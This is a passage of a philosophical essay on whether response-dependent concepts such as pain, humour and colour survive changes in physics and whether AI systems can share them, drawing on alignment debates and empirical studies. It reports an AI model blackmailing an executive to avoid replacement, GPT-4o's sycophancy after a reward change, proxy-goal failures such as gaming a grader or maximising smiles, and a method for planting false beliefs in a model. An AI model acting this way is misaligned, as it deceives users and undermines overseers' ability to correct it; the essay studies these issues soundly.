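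*Evaluating the Infinite* recommends another repair, which uses hyperreal numbers, a system in which an infinite total plus 5 is larger than the total alone. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, argue that many ways of extending theories of total value to infinite worlds let people ignore whatever they can't affect. People who can affect only a limited region can then reason as if nothing else existed.

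### No shared present

Expansionism measures distances in time as well as space, and Einstein's special theory of relativity makes such distances depend on the observer. So does the question of which distant events are happening now. For two observers who pass each other at a low speed v, the disagreement about what is happening now at a distance d ahead is about:

Δt = vd/c²

Two observers moving relative to each other at 300 metres per second, a millionth of the speed of light, disagree by 100 years about which events are happening now in a galaxy 100 million light years away. Someone there may be alive now according to one observer and not yet born according to the other, and neither is mistaken.

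In Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018), a programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds an AI on the principle that only people who exist now matter morally. The programmer then dies, and the AI adopts relativity. It could define "now" by its own motion, but two copies moving at different speeds might disagree by centuries about when a distant person starts to matter. Even the Earth's rotation could make people start and then stop mattering. The AI could adopt a standard frame of reference, as people use a standard time zone, but any choice would be somewhat arbitrary.

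It could also use light cones, on which all observers agree. An event's future light cone contains everything that a signal from it could reach at or below the speed of light, and its past light cone contains everything from which such a signal could have reached it. Suppose we ignore the expansion of space. If only people born in the AI's past light cone matter, a baby born today in the galaxy 100 million light years away won't matter for 100 million years. If everyone born outside its future light cone matters, all the babies born there in the next 100 million years matter already. The AI could also abandon the principle and guess what its programmer would have wanted instead. Bayesian Investor found all of these options somewhat counter-intuitive.

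Relativity also raises a problem for expansionism, the proposed repair for infinite worlds. Wilkinson imagines a planet, Erid, whose people will go on living happy lives forever. A visit by spacecraft would set the planet's whole system moving very slightly, without making anyone better or worse off. But expansionism implies that the visit makes the world worse if we treat the undisturbed planet as at rest, and better if we treat the moving one as at rest. Wilkinson thinks it absurd that people could improve an outcome by speeding up.

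His solution replaces ordinary distance with the spacetime interval. In one dimension of space, this is s² = Δx² − Δt², in units where the speed of light is 1. Observers at every speed agree on the interval, and using it makes the two versions of Erid equally good. A region within a fixed interval of a point can be infinitely large, so he uses only sequences of regions whose overlap with the agent's future light cone is finite.

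The length of a pain doesn't need such a repair. A headache that lasts an hour by the sufferer's clock lasts an hour and 40 minutes for an observer moving past the sufferer at four-fifths of the speed of light. But any observer can calculate how long it lasts by the sufferer's clock, and that is presumably the length that matters to the sufferer.

### Is it only a problem about adding?

A defender of the reply to Tegmark can say that response-dependence is meant to explain what makes something painful, not to guarantee that totals survive new physics. In all four cases, the people in pain are still in pain. An agent that wanted as many stars as possible would also have trouble with an infinite universe, and one that wanted many stars to exist *now* would have trouble with relativity. So the problem seems to come from the rules for adding things up.

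This defence works well for infinite worlds and relativity. It is less convincing for duplicate brains, where the agent has to know whether there is one pain or two before it can add anything up. Competent users of the word "painful" disagree about this, and Bostrom thinks all the physical facts are already clear. The formula V(p) = v(r(p)) takes a pattern of responses as its input, and that pattern ought to include how many times each response occurs. The problem with Everett's branches is partly of this kind, since even philosophers who accept the same physics disagree about whether future selves can be counted.

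The defence also leaves a problem for the fourth premise, which was that a goal stays well defined if it uses response-dependent concepts. Most goals about large-scale pain are about totals. The premise holds for some choices without a rule for adding up responses. If a drug relieves a patient in every branch and harms nobody, giving it is better than not giving it, whether we count the branches or weight them. For totals, we have to add the condition that the rule for combining responses also stays well defined. A designer could try to write such a rule in advance, but one working before Einstein would have had no reason to specify whose "now" it meant.

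Unlike de Blanc's utility functions, Saunders's ratios and Wilkinson's comparisons don't assign a number to each world. They may still be enough, since an agent only has to choose between its options. But expansionism can fail to rank some of those options. If the difference in value between two worlds keeps alternating between +1 and −1 as the region grows, neither world is better and they aren't equally good. The agent would then need some other way to choose between them, however well it understood pain.

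## Can an AI without human responses share the concept?

An agent could have a perfect rule for adding up pains and still be wrong about which things hurt. People seldom misjudge each other's pain badly, because anyone who has trapped a finger in a door knows roughly how it feels for somebody else. The reply to Tegmark depends on this shared experience. People kept using "funny" for the same jokes through several theories of matter because they kept laughing at them. An AI may never have laughed or been hurt, so it would need some other way to keep applying "funny" and "painful" to the same things we do.

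### Reflective concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) looked for the one belief that would explain most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky about AI. His best guess was that Yudkowsky expects an advanced AI to have an ontology alien to ours, at least where it matters.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that it depends on the concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world that it has to predict. He expected less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in *reflective concepts*, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals as well as on the environment. His example was "easy to understand", because people judge a proof easy partly by how much effort it takes them. An AI with nothing like effort might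 sort proofs by how well each of seven methods works on them, or only by whether it can follow them at all. He added that "easy to understand" might still be general enough for an AI to have a matching concept.

Another comment under Wentworth's post listed "appealing" as a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as non-reflective. One participant objected that marriage is reflective too, since a priest may hold that an annulled couple were never married while their neighbours hold that they were. But an AI could learn the priest's rules and the neighbours' rules separately, whereas nobody has a set of rules for "appealing" that it could learn.

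Yudkowsky thought that human values are heavily reflective and that most people fail to notice this because they project the boundary onto the world. Another participant in the thread gave two reasons to agree with him about values. Much of what people want for its own sake is a state of their own, such as being happy or free of pain, and people also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, a robot that tries to minimise the amount of blue in the universe has to consider itself only if it is blue.

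Some concepts are both reflective and response-dependent, but the two categories differ. A response-dependent concept is tied to the responses of some group of subjects, and the thinker need not belong to that group. "Tasty to cats" is response-dependent, but people apply it by looking at how cats respond. "Tasty" is reflective for a human speaker, while "tasty to humans" would be as much a fact about the environment for an AI as "tasty to cats" is for us. Yudkowsky's point therefore leaves open whether an AI could have the concept, but it shows that the AI would have to get it in a different way than humans do.

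### What physics leaves out

Lights with very different spectra can look the same colour, which is why colour words could stay in use through several theories of light. The same fact makes colour hard to learn for anyone who can't see it. In the simplified model of the eye, the lights (3, 2, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 0, 7) match, while (3, 3, 4, 1) looks different from both. A learner without eyes could measure all three spectra perfectly and have no reason to group the first two together.

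The learner would need very little information about people to do better. Suppose people could report their cone responses directly. The learner shows them one unit of light in band 1 alone, then in band 2 alone, and so on through band 4. The four reports are the four columns of the table of sensitivities, which lets the learner calculate the response to any light by multiplying and adding. The table's twelve numbers describe human eyes, so no theory of light could have supplied them.

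Amusement is harder, since nobody has a short table for it, but an AI would likewise have to get its information from people and not from the physics of sound. Yudkowsky's *Unnatural Categories* (2008) describes another difficulty, which is that people draw the boundaries of some categories according to what they care about, so even someone who knew where things cluster in the world might not find them. Doctors can agree on every measurement of a patient whose heart beats on a ventilator but whose brain has stopped working, and his family may still argue about whether he is dead, because they are partly arguing about how to treat him. An AI that learned the word "dead" from ordinary corpses and living people would have seen nothing that settles this case.

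### Asking people

An AI could use "appealing" to mean whatever people find appealing. People often defer to one another in this way. Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he deferred to people who could.

People who have been blind from birth use colour words in this way. Locke described a blind man who worked hard to learn what scarlet was and finally said that it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that nobody could get the idea of a colour from words.

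Later research suggests that words can convey more than he supposed. In 2021, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues compared blind and sighted adults. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour much as the sighted participants did. Both groups expected two bananas to share a colour, and two stop signs as well, because colour matters to a stop sign's function. They were less sure that two cars would match. The groups also made similar predictions about invented objects and gave similar explanations. The blind participants had apparently learned a working theory of colour from other people's talk.

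In a 2007 study of how people judge similarity, Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill gave blind and sighted participants three items at a time and asked which was the odd one out. Colour influenced sighted people's choices among fruits and vegetables, but it had no detectable influence on blind people's choices, even when they knew the items' colours.

This evidence gives some support to deference, since it shows that a person can understand much about a response without ever having it. But an AI would start with less. Blind people taste, hear, feel pain and laugh, so they already know what it is for something to affect someone in a certain way, and can understand colour as another case of this. They also live among sighted people who can answer new questions about colour. If everyone else lost their sight, a blind person would still know that bananas are yellow, but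 could no longer ask what colour a newly discovered fruit is.

The AI would also have to know which human reactions to defer to. One commenter under Wentworth's post compared people to a thermostat. We say that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees, but we could equally say that it wants its own sensor or the whole world to be at 20 degrees, and nothing in the device determines which is right. If it breaks, we could say that it has changed its mind or that it wants to be repaired. The commenter thought that a superintelligent AI would have the same problem with us, and that it would still have to interpret what we want, however intelligent it was.

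Unlike thermostats, people can say what they meant. If an AI mistook a groan at a pun for a sign of pain, the listener could correct it. But the correction is another reaction that the AI has to interpret, and someone who groans and says "that was terrible" may have enjoyed the pun.

### Responses of its own

An AI might have responses that play the part that feelings play for us. In reinforcement learning, a program gives the AI a number, its reward, for what it does, and training makes the actions that brought high reward more likely. We can write a basic equation for this:

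x is good-for-the-AI if and only if x would bring the AI a high reward in training conditions.

This concept would survive a revolution in physics about as well as "red" does, but the subject in the equation is the AI. Fred and the bug-eyed monster each had its own fixed, well-defined function for scoring women. If people hand out the rewards, the AI's function will resemble theirs at first, but it will also contain whatever mistakes they made. Suppose the judges of an AI's jokes tend to give high marks to long ones, because length looks like effort. The judges would consider a high mark for a long, dull joke a mistake, but the AI would count the joke as good.

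Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that current AI systems have any responses of the relevant kind. He traces values to the need of living things to maintain themselves. An animal that ate every berry it found would soon be poisoned, so evolution gave animals a sense of taste that makes them spit out bitter ones. Taste thus eliminates harmful choices that the animal's death would otherwise eliminate. Language models produce text for other people's purposes and don't have to maintain themselves, so in his view they have no drive of their own and lack the bodily vulnerability that feeling requires.

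If Heylighen is right, an AI of this kind can't anchor "painful" in its own pain, because it has none. His argument is more convincing about a program that answers questions than about an agent that has learned through millions of trials to protect its progress on a task. Such an agent might have something that works like frustration, but its responses would still concern its own troubles. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post suggested that an AI might think about a task in terms of electricity or computing time where a human thinks in terms of willpower. An agent that used electricity to judge how hard things are for people would wrongly rate long division as harder than bereavement.

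A designer could try to give an AI human responses by copying the human brain. The same participant considered uploading, which means simulating a particular person's brain on a computer. The copy should find the same things funny as that person, as far as the simulation is accurate, but its concepts would drift from ours wherever details of the computer affected the simulation. People already differ in this way to a smaller degree, and some feel no pain because of a genetic condition. Copying would solve the problem by creating a new human subject, with all the faults of one, and nobody yet knows how to do it.

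### A model of human responses

An AI can't ask people about everything, so at some point it will have to rely on a model of how they would respond. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth explained why it is hard to say what such a model should contain. People's values concern *latent variables*, things they infer but don't observe directly. For example, a mother wants her son to be happy, not just to look happy. His happiness is a variable in her model of the world. An AI that wants what she wants has to find the thing in its own model that corresponds to her variable, and there may be no such thing. Wentworth asked what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts.

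In the formula V(p) = v(r(p)), most of the difficulty is in r, because the AI needs a version of r that can identify happiness in whatever terms the AI uses.

In the comments on his post, Wentworth described an extreme version of the difficulty, in which an AI models the whole world as quantum fields, the basic items of present particle physics. Its model includes people as patterns in the fields, but the AI never uses the concept of a person. To give this AI a human goal, we would have to state the goal in terms of quantum fields. Nobody expects a real AI to work this way, since the calculations are impossibly large, but the case shows how an AI could be highly capable without using our ontology.

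A reader replied that such an AI could surely adopt human concepts when it needed them, as a physicist uses Newton's laws to solve an exam question. Wentworth asked why it would bother, when it could pass the exam by working out which marks on the paper would make the grader's hand write a tick. He said he was playing devil's advocate and mostly agreed with the reader. But his answer shows that predicting what people do, even perfectly, doesn't require thinking about them as people do.

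The reader then proposed giving the AI the goal of acting in ways that people would accept, since it could easily predict what they would say if asked. Another participant answered that this works only while there is somebody to ask. While a human overseer is present, the AI can correctly calculate whether the fields that make up her body will produce sounds of approval. Once she has gone, "Would she accept this?" is a question about a hypothetical event, and the AI has to answer it from what it learned while she was there.

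What it learned depends on how people trained it. They can't point to the overseer inside the AI's model, because all they would see there is numbers describing fields. What they can do is reward the AI whenever its output matches hers, and hope that it matches by modelling her. Suppose the overseer is a philosopher whose opinions the AI learns to predict. At least three things could explain its success:

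| What the AI tracks | While the philosopher is in the room | After she has left |
|---|---|---|
| The philosopher's opinions | Her answer | The answer she would give |
| Sound waves in one part of the room | Her answer | Whatever noise is there |
| The memory of the computer that holds her books | Her answer | Whatever the computer holds next |

The middle column is the same in every row, so training does not favor one row over another. An AI that followed the second or third row would still pursue a definite goal, but that goal would have nothing to do with philosophy.

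The rows for sound waves and computer memory are far-fetched, but the simplified model of the eye shows the same failure without them. Suppose the learner's training lights contained no light from band 4. The learner has the right sensitivities for the first three bands and assumes that no cone responds to the fourth, so it predicts the responses to every training light correctly. The lights (3, 2, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 0, 7) both produce responses of (11, 8, 5) in people, but the learner predicts (10, 8, 5) for the first and (4, 8, 5) for the second. It therefore judges two matching lights to be very different.

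The overseer's absence is a particular problem for the rigid reading, which ties a concept to the responses of people as they are now. An agent that follows this reading for a thousand years will spend most of that time inferring how people who have died would have responded. On the flexible reading, the agent could still ask living people, but it could gain by changing them.

### Could better training fix it?

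One critic in the thread thought the worry amounted to the AI possibly failing to generalise, which is an ordinary problem in machine learning. The critic argued that an AI trained on a philosopher's books would have to read her opinions out of its simulation repeatedly, so it would become very good at doing so. The critic also thought that somebody could always be present to check. The participant who had described the missing overseer replied that people won't check every output of a widely used system, and that some situations will be too complicated for them to judge. This participant also doubted that any experiment could show how an AI behaves when no experimenter is there.

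The critic is right that trainers can remove the crudest proxies by varying the conditions. If the philosopher sometimes answers from another room, an AI that listens to one patch of air will give wrong answers and lose reward. A single training light with something in band 4 would have exposed the other learner too. But trainers have to think of each variation, or come across it by luck, and they can't include situations that nobody will face until the AI creates them.

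Testing with people present also misses some of what people care about. *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* points out that enjoyment of a meal can depend on what else was on the menu, even when the diner got the dish she liked best. A model that learned to predict pleasure from dishes alone would be accurate in a canteen that offers the same choices every day, but would go wrong when the choices changed.

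### Natural abstraction

Whether the AI tracks the philosopher or the air depends largely on which concepts it learns easily. The *natural abstraction* hypothesis holds that very different minds will form many of the same concepts, because those concepts summarise the world efficiently. For example, a mind can predict how a thrown stone will fly from its mass, shape, speed and spin, without keeping track of every atom. If the hypothesis is true and "what this person thinks" is another efficient summary, then an AI trained on the philosopher's answers will probably track the philosopher.

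An AI that already has a concept may need far fewer labels to identify it as the one we mean. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to sort 40 scenes into appealing and unappealing. If the AI regards every way as equally likely, it can't learn anything about the last scene from labels for the other 39. But if it has already formed 1,000 concepts for its own purposes and ours is among them, ten well-chosen yes-or-no answers could be enough to pick it out, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

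Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is mostly true, but he put the chance that Yudkowsky is right to reject it at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. If Yudkowsky is right, he thought, a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate. His simplified story assumes that human concepts can't be translated into the AI's ontology at all. His real concern was that a translation might exist but be so long that people would have to instil it more precisely than they can.

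Some concepts are better candidates for sharing than others. A participant in the thread thought diamond was a clear natural abstraction, since it is carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. The participant thought "human" was much less clear, since people already disagree about its boundaries and would disagree more if they could make new variations on human beings. A former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalled that Yudkowsky used to be the more optimistic of the two about changes of ontology, because he thought the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond was stable.

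An AI without human responses would find "atom" and "diamond" easier to learn than "funny". The reply to Tegmark treated "funny" as safer than "atom", because new physics can show that there are no atoms but can't show that people don't laugh. These rankings are compatible because the reply concerns whether a concept people already have still applies after physics changes, not how easily an AI could acquire it.

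A commenter on Wentworth's post connected natural abstraction with changes in physics. They guessed that the important thing is that causes act locally in space and time, so universes with very different laws but the same kind of locality would give rise to many of the same high-level concepts, including those of minds and reasoning. If so, a new theory of particles shouldn't change an AI's concept of a mind, as long as the theory keeps the everyday structure of space and time.

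### Does predicting people require our concepts?

Humans are part of the environment, so the case for natural abstraction can extend to their responses. A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that human behaviour affects so much of the world that any efficient model will contain human values in some form. Treating people as pursuing goals makes them predictable with little computation. The commenter also expected, with less confidence, that an AI would represent how people's values would develop if they thought more, much as the commenter could guess what a young cousin would come to care about.

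Someone objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. The reply was that a good predictor would represent both. Knowing the right answer helps to predict students' mistakes in mathematics, and in the same way, knowing what people's ideals are helps to predict their fumbling attempts to describe them. The objector accepted that an AI would understand all this, but doubted that either people's behaviour or their professed ideals are coherent enough to guide an AI in circumstances very unlike the present.

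The argument from prediction doesn't show that training will give an AI the right goal. If an AI represents what people do, what they say and what they would endorse, "human values" could mean any of the three, and training has to attach the goal to the right one. A representation of what earns approval from the people who run the training would fit the training data better than any of these.

Other participants argued that an AI would need these concepts to be dangerous. If it had no notion of "easy to understand", it might bore or baffle the people it was trying to persuade. Another commenter argued more broadly that an AI whose ontology had nothing in common with ours couldn't read our books. It would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments, and people could switch it off long before it finished. An AI that shared enough with us to learn our science could probably learn our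 values too.

The broad argument works against a wholly alien AI, but Yudkowsky's view in the thread is more selective. He expects AIs to share the concepts that physics textbooks need but to lack many concepts about how people respond to things, so an AI could follow the chapter on electrons without sharing our sense of which chapters are enjoyable. Persuasion is a better test because it depends on people's responses. An AI might predict which sentences will persuade people without any general concept of ease, as Wentworth's exam candidate predicted the grader's hand. That takes far more calculation than using a rough idea of what people find easy, so a real AI with limited computing power would have good reason to form the idea.

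About a year and a half after the original exchange, Wentworth returned to Yudkowsky's example. He thought that "easy for a human to understand" might well be a natural concept for any mind that has to predict humans, though he wasn't confident. But he agreed that an AI would use it very differently, because people use it to decide whether to keep reading, while an AI would use it to predict when they will stop. Connolly and colleagues found a similar difference between sighted people and blind people who knew the colours of vegetables.

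### Having the concept without the goal

An AI might share our concept of pain perfectly and have no wish to spare anybody pain, just as a skilled torturer understands pain very well and uses that understanding to hurt people. The argument from prediction therefore concerns only what the AI knows. The participant who made it saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to resemble the human values it represents.

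Heylighen retells an old dispute that depended on this difference. Bill Hibbard had proposed building superintelligent machines to maximise human happiness. Yudkowsky objected that if such a machine measured its success by counting smiling faces, its most efficient plan would be to fill the universe with tiny pictures of smiles. Hibbard and others have replied that a machine that confused happiness with pictures of smiles would hardly be intelligent. They are right that it would know the difference. But if it was rewarded for producing smiles, and smiles always accompanied happiness during training, it might have acquired the goal of producing smiles. Knowing that smiles aren't happiness would then give it no reason to stop.

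Heylighen thinks the separation of intelligence from values doesn't apply to language models. Any real decision involves endless considerations, and a mind needs values to pick out the few that matter. Language models get theirs from human writing, along with everything else they know. He concludes that the real task is to make sure they apply those values intelligently. This is a good explanation of how a model without a body could come to know what people care about. But human writing also contains the values of swindlers and tyrants, and a model has to know what they would find relevant to continue their speeches, so something other than the writing must determine whose values it acts on.

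In his first comment, Yudkowsky raised this problem separately from the problem of reflective concepts. Even if an AI's ontology contained a reasonably short translation of what its builders want, he doubted that machine learning could reliably make the AI aim at it. He suspected that he and Wentworth disagreed more about this than about reflective concepts. Wentworth replied that he didn't expect this kind of training to work either. He mentioned a different hope, "retargeting the search". An advanced AI may contain a general process for finding ways to reach a target, along with a concept of what people want. If researchers could identify both, they might be able to set the concept as the target directly. This would avoid the ambiguity of training by reward, but researchers would have to recognise the right concept.

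People also disagree about how close an AI's goal has to be to ours. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building a superhuman AI with present methods would be fatal. One argument for their pessimism is that training gives AIs a mix of strange drives that produce good behaviour only under familiar conditions. A reply to the book, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, accepts that this worry has force, but treats it as less serious for AIs of intermediate ability, because they have fewer opportunities to put their odd concepts to extreme tests. People could use these AIs to help make later systems safe. In the thread under Wentworth's post, another writer doubted that even an extreme test would always be fatal. An AI devoted to its own peculiar concept of a human might fill the world with beings that we would still recognise as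 human in the ways that matter, as we might recognise an uploaded mind.

A blind man can want to buy his sister a red scarf even though he lacks the visual response to red. He asks a shop assistant for a red one and returns it if his sister tells him it's green. This works more because he lets people who can see correct him than because his own idea of red is accurate. AI researchers call a similar willingness to accept correction *corrigibility*. Yudkowsky counted corrigibility as a reflective concept too, which would make it as hard to convey as our values, though he has also hoped that it has a simple core that even aliens would recognise.

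Wentworth later doubted that corrigibility is reflective at all. Someone who goes out to buy eggs for a friend's cake has reason not to spend all the friend's money on eggs, and to come home if the friend decides to make soup instead. These reasons exist because the errand is part of a larger plan, and they don't depend on what the shopper finds delicious. If Wentworth is right, an AI could learn to behave like the shopper without sharing our concepts of "delicious" or "painful". People could then correct its mistakes about both as long as they were there to notice them.

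## What do present language models show?

A language model learns from text, so it is in much the same position as Locke's blind man, who had heard a great deal about scarlet but never seen it. Developers also train many models on pictures, and most on people's ratings of their answers. Each kind of training gives a model some information about human responses. Researchers can measure how much by comparing the model's judgements with people's, but only for cases that people have already judged. It is harder to find out how a model would apply "red" or "painful" after its ontology changed, and few experiments come close to testing this.

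### Colour from words and from pictures

CIELAB is a map of colours in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that models trained only on text recover part of this map. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) reported that people and large language models arrange colours by similarity in corresponding ways.

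The more recent paper *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) tested six models on thousands of colour names that people had written, from "dark green" to "garden's darkest night". Five of the models had learned from text alone. A language model processes a phrase in steps called layers, each of which turns the phrase into a new list of numbers. The paper measured whether the names of similar-looking colours had similar lists at each layer. The match was weak, with scores from about 0 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with CIELAB. Scores were highest in the early and middle layers and fell towards the output. The lists for the same colours in different languages matched one another better, with scores from 0.15 to 0.7.

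Yet a simple classifier that read the best layers could still sort colours into categories with 96.7 per cent accuracy. The models resemble the blind people who knew what colour each vegetable was but didn't use colour to judge which vegetables were alike. The low scores may also be partly due to the names, since one contributor had called a colour "girlfriend", and even a sighted person couldn't work out the shade from that.

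Models trained on pictures do better, though how much better depends on the test. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compared eleven image encoders, programs that turn a picture into a list of numbers, with a model of colour naming based on a survey of 2,496 people. In the naming model, a colour can be partly red and partly grey. The two encoders trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures agreed with it best, with a correlation of 0.67. The other nine scored between 0.44 and 0.58. When Igali and Shamoi removed the agreement that CIELAB distances could explain, the best score was 0.47 and no other type of encoder got above 0.28.

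Wickramanayaka and Oizumi (2025) used a different standard, people's judgements of how similar 93 colours look. According to *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications* (2026), they tested 16 networks and found that only CLIP models, which learn by matching pictures to captions, reproduced the fine structure of the judgements. CLIP models had no such advantage in Igali and Shamoi's comparison. The two studies tested different sets of networks, but the standard probably matters too. A basic equation for "red" has to specify one response, and judging how similar two colours look is a different response from naming them.

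Other tests find clear gaps between models and people. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compared the smallest colour differences that image encoders register with the smallest that people notice. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the best encoders scored about 0.22. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested 162 models on 100 words and found that the range of colours a model confidently linked to a word often differed from the range people agree on. More training data didn't fix this unless the data had been carefully selected.

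Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, asked models that handle both pictures and text to rate how alike the rocks looked in each of the 64,620 possible pairs of 360 photographs. The researchers then worked out which features the ratings depended on. The correlation between OpenAI's GPT-4o and people was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for the difference between red and green. The red-green correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers used ten dimensions in the analysis instead of eight, so GPT-4o's ratings did depend on hue, but less than people's do.

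Cameras complicate all the results for pictures. An ordinary image file stores three numbers for each point, for red, green and blue, because human eyes have three types of cone. The lights (3, 2, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 0, 7) in the simplified model of the eye look the same to people, and a camera built to imitate the eye would also record them as the same. An image-trained model therefore groups many physically different lights as people do because engineers built human vision into its input. This link to human vision would survive a new theory of light as long as the cameras kept working, but it doesn't show that a model given whole spectra would group lights as people do. The link also fails for a colour like olo, which no photograph can contain.

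### Predicting what makes people laugh

The *New Yorker* regularly prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. Readers then rate the entries, giving researchers a large record of what people find funny. In 2023, Jack Hessel and colleagues found that models were far worse than people at understanding these captions. In 2025, Zhou, Chen and colleagues reported in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* that a model ranked captions with 82.4 per cent accuracy, against an earlier best of 67 per cent. They judged this to be on a par with leading human experts.

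Researchers gave a language model better descriptions of cartoons and trained it on readers' preferences. Telling the model to answer as a particular type of person had made little difference to how well it judged funniness, but training it on the preferences helped a lot. We would expect this if funniness depends on human responses, since the preferences gave the model more information about those responses.

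The ratings record how much the captions amused readers, so the 82.4 per cent measures how well the model predicts what they liked. Readers might withdraw some of those ratings after discussing the captions, but the model had no examples of this. If funniness depends on people's standards s as well as their responses r, the model learned mainly about r.

Models show a different weakness with puns. In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues (2025) altered sentences so that they kept the shape of a pun but lost the double meaning. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" stops being a pun if "chaotic" replaces "a joke". Models still tended to report a pun. On unfamiliar wordplay, their success at telling puns from ordinary sentences could drop to about 20 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The models had apparently learned what puns usually look like.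 In the original collections of puns, the usual look and the double meaning went together, just as the philosopher's opinions went together with sound waves in one part of the room, so the researchers had to change the sentences to find out which of the two the models were following.

### Desperation, fear and stipulated pain

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for emotions inside the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked the model to write short stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each one. They then looked for the same patterns in other settings. In one test, a user claimed to have taken a painkiller. When the researchers raised the claimed dose to a dangerous level, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger and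 the pattern for "calm" grew weaker.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding such a pattern to its activity while it works. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Blackmail became more common when researchers added the "desperate" pattern and less common when they added the "calm" pattern.

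The patterns therefore affect what the model does, but this doesn't show that it feels desperate. A program that continues stories about desperate people needs some representation of desperation and of what desperate people do. The researchers found the patterns using stories about other characters, and the model may use the same knowledge when it writes the assistant's part. Functionalists would take the effect on behaviour more seriously than Kripke would, but they would still want to see much more of the role that desperation or pain plays in a living creature, such as a connection with injury, lasting distress and relief.

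In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues gave nine models a game in which the stated aim was to score as many points as possible. They told the models that the highest-scoring option also carried a pain penalty, and varied its severity. In another version, a lower-scoring option carried a pleasure reward. In at least one version, five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mostly chose points until the stated pain or pleasure passed a certain intensity, then mostly switched. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was said to be.

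The researchers told the models about pain in this game but did nothing that might have caused it. A model that had read how people treat pain would know that they accept mild pain for a reward and refuse severe pain, and could choose accordingly without feeling anything. The game also measures avoidance. Berridge's experiments on rats show that an animal can pursue something without enjoying it, so even a real tendency to avoid the "painful" option would leave open whether anything was unpleasant. Asking a model how it feels doesn't help much either, because developers train models in how to answer that question.

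These experiments are better evidence about concepts than about feelings. The models represent fear in a way that extends to situations not described as frightening, and some of them treat pain as a matter of degree. But steering also shows why nobody should define an AI's goal in terms of the AI's own internal patterns. An agent told to reduce the strength of its "afraid" pattern could succeed by altering the pattern directly, without making the person who had taken too many painkillers any safer.

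### When approval parted from what it stood for

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter people. It praised bad ideas and, in OpenAI's words, was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained what happened in two posts, the second titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

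OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. For this update it had added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs give them 5 and 9. The reward is a weighted average of the two signals:

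| Weight on the thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8×8 + 0.2×5 = 7.4 | 0.8×6 + 0.2×9 = 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5×8 + 0.5×5 = 6.5 | 0.5×6 + 0.5×9 = 7.5 |

Training favours honesty with the first weight and flattery with the second, although neither signal has changed its opinion of either answer.

OpenAI's automatic tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

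Users gave OpenAI's update thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI wanted a thumbs-up to indicate that an answer had helped somebody, but people may also give one because they enjoy being praised. Once training began to select for thumbs-ups, they became a less reliable sign of help, although no theory of physics or psychology had changed. A goal can thus be well defined, refer to real human responses and still be wrong, because the designer chose a response that only usually accompanies the right one.

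The episode also supports the comparison with the blind man and the scarf. People noticed the flattery within days, complained, and got the old version back. The fix depended on their ability to recognise flattery, which the feedback buttons could not record.

### Teaching a model false physics

Researchers can come closest to simulating a revolution in physics for a language model by convincing it of something false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims and the model Llama 3.3 70B. The most relevant claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the pull between them to an eighth, instead of the actual quarter.

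For each claim, the researchers had another model write tens of thousands of documents, such as textbook passages and news stories, from a world in which the claim was true. They then trained Llama further on 40,000 of these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with stating the claim in Llama's instructions and with editing Llama's internal numbers.

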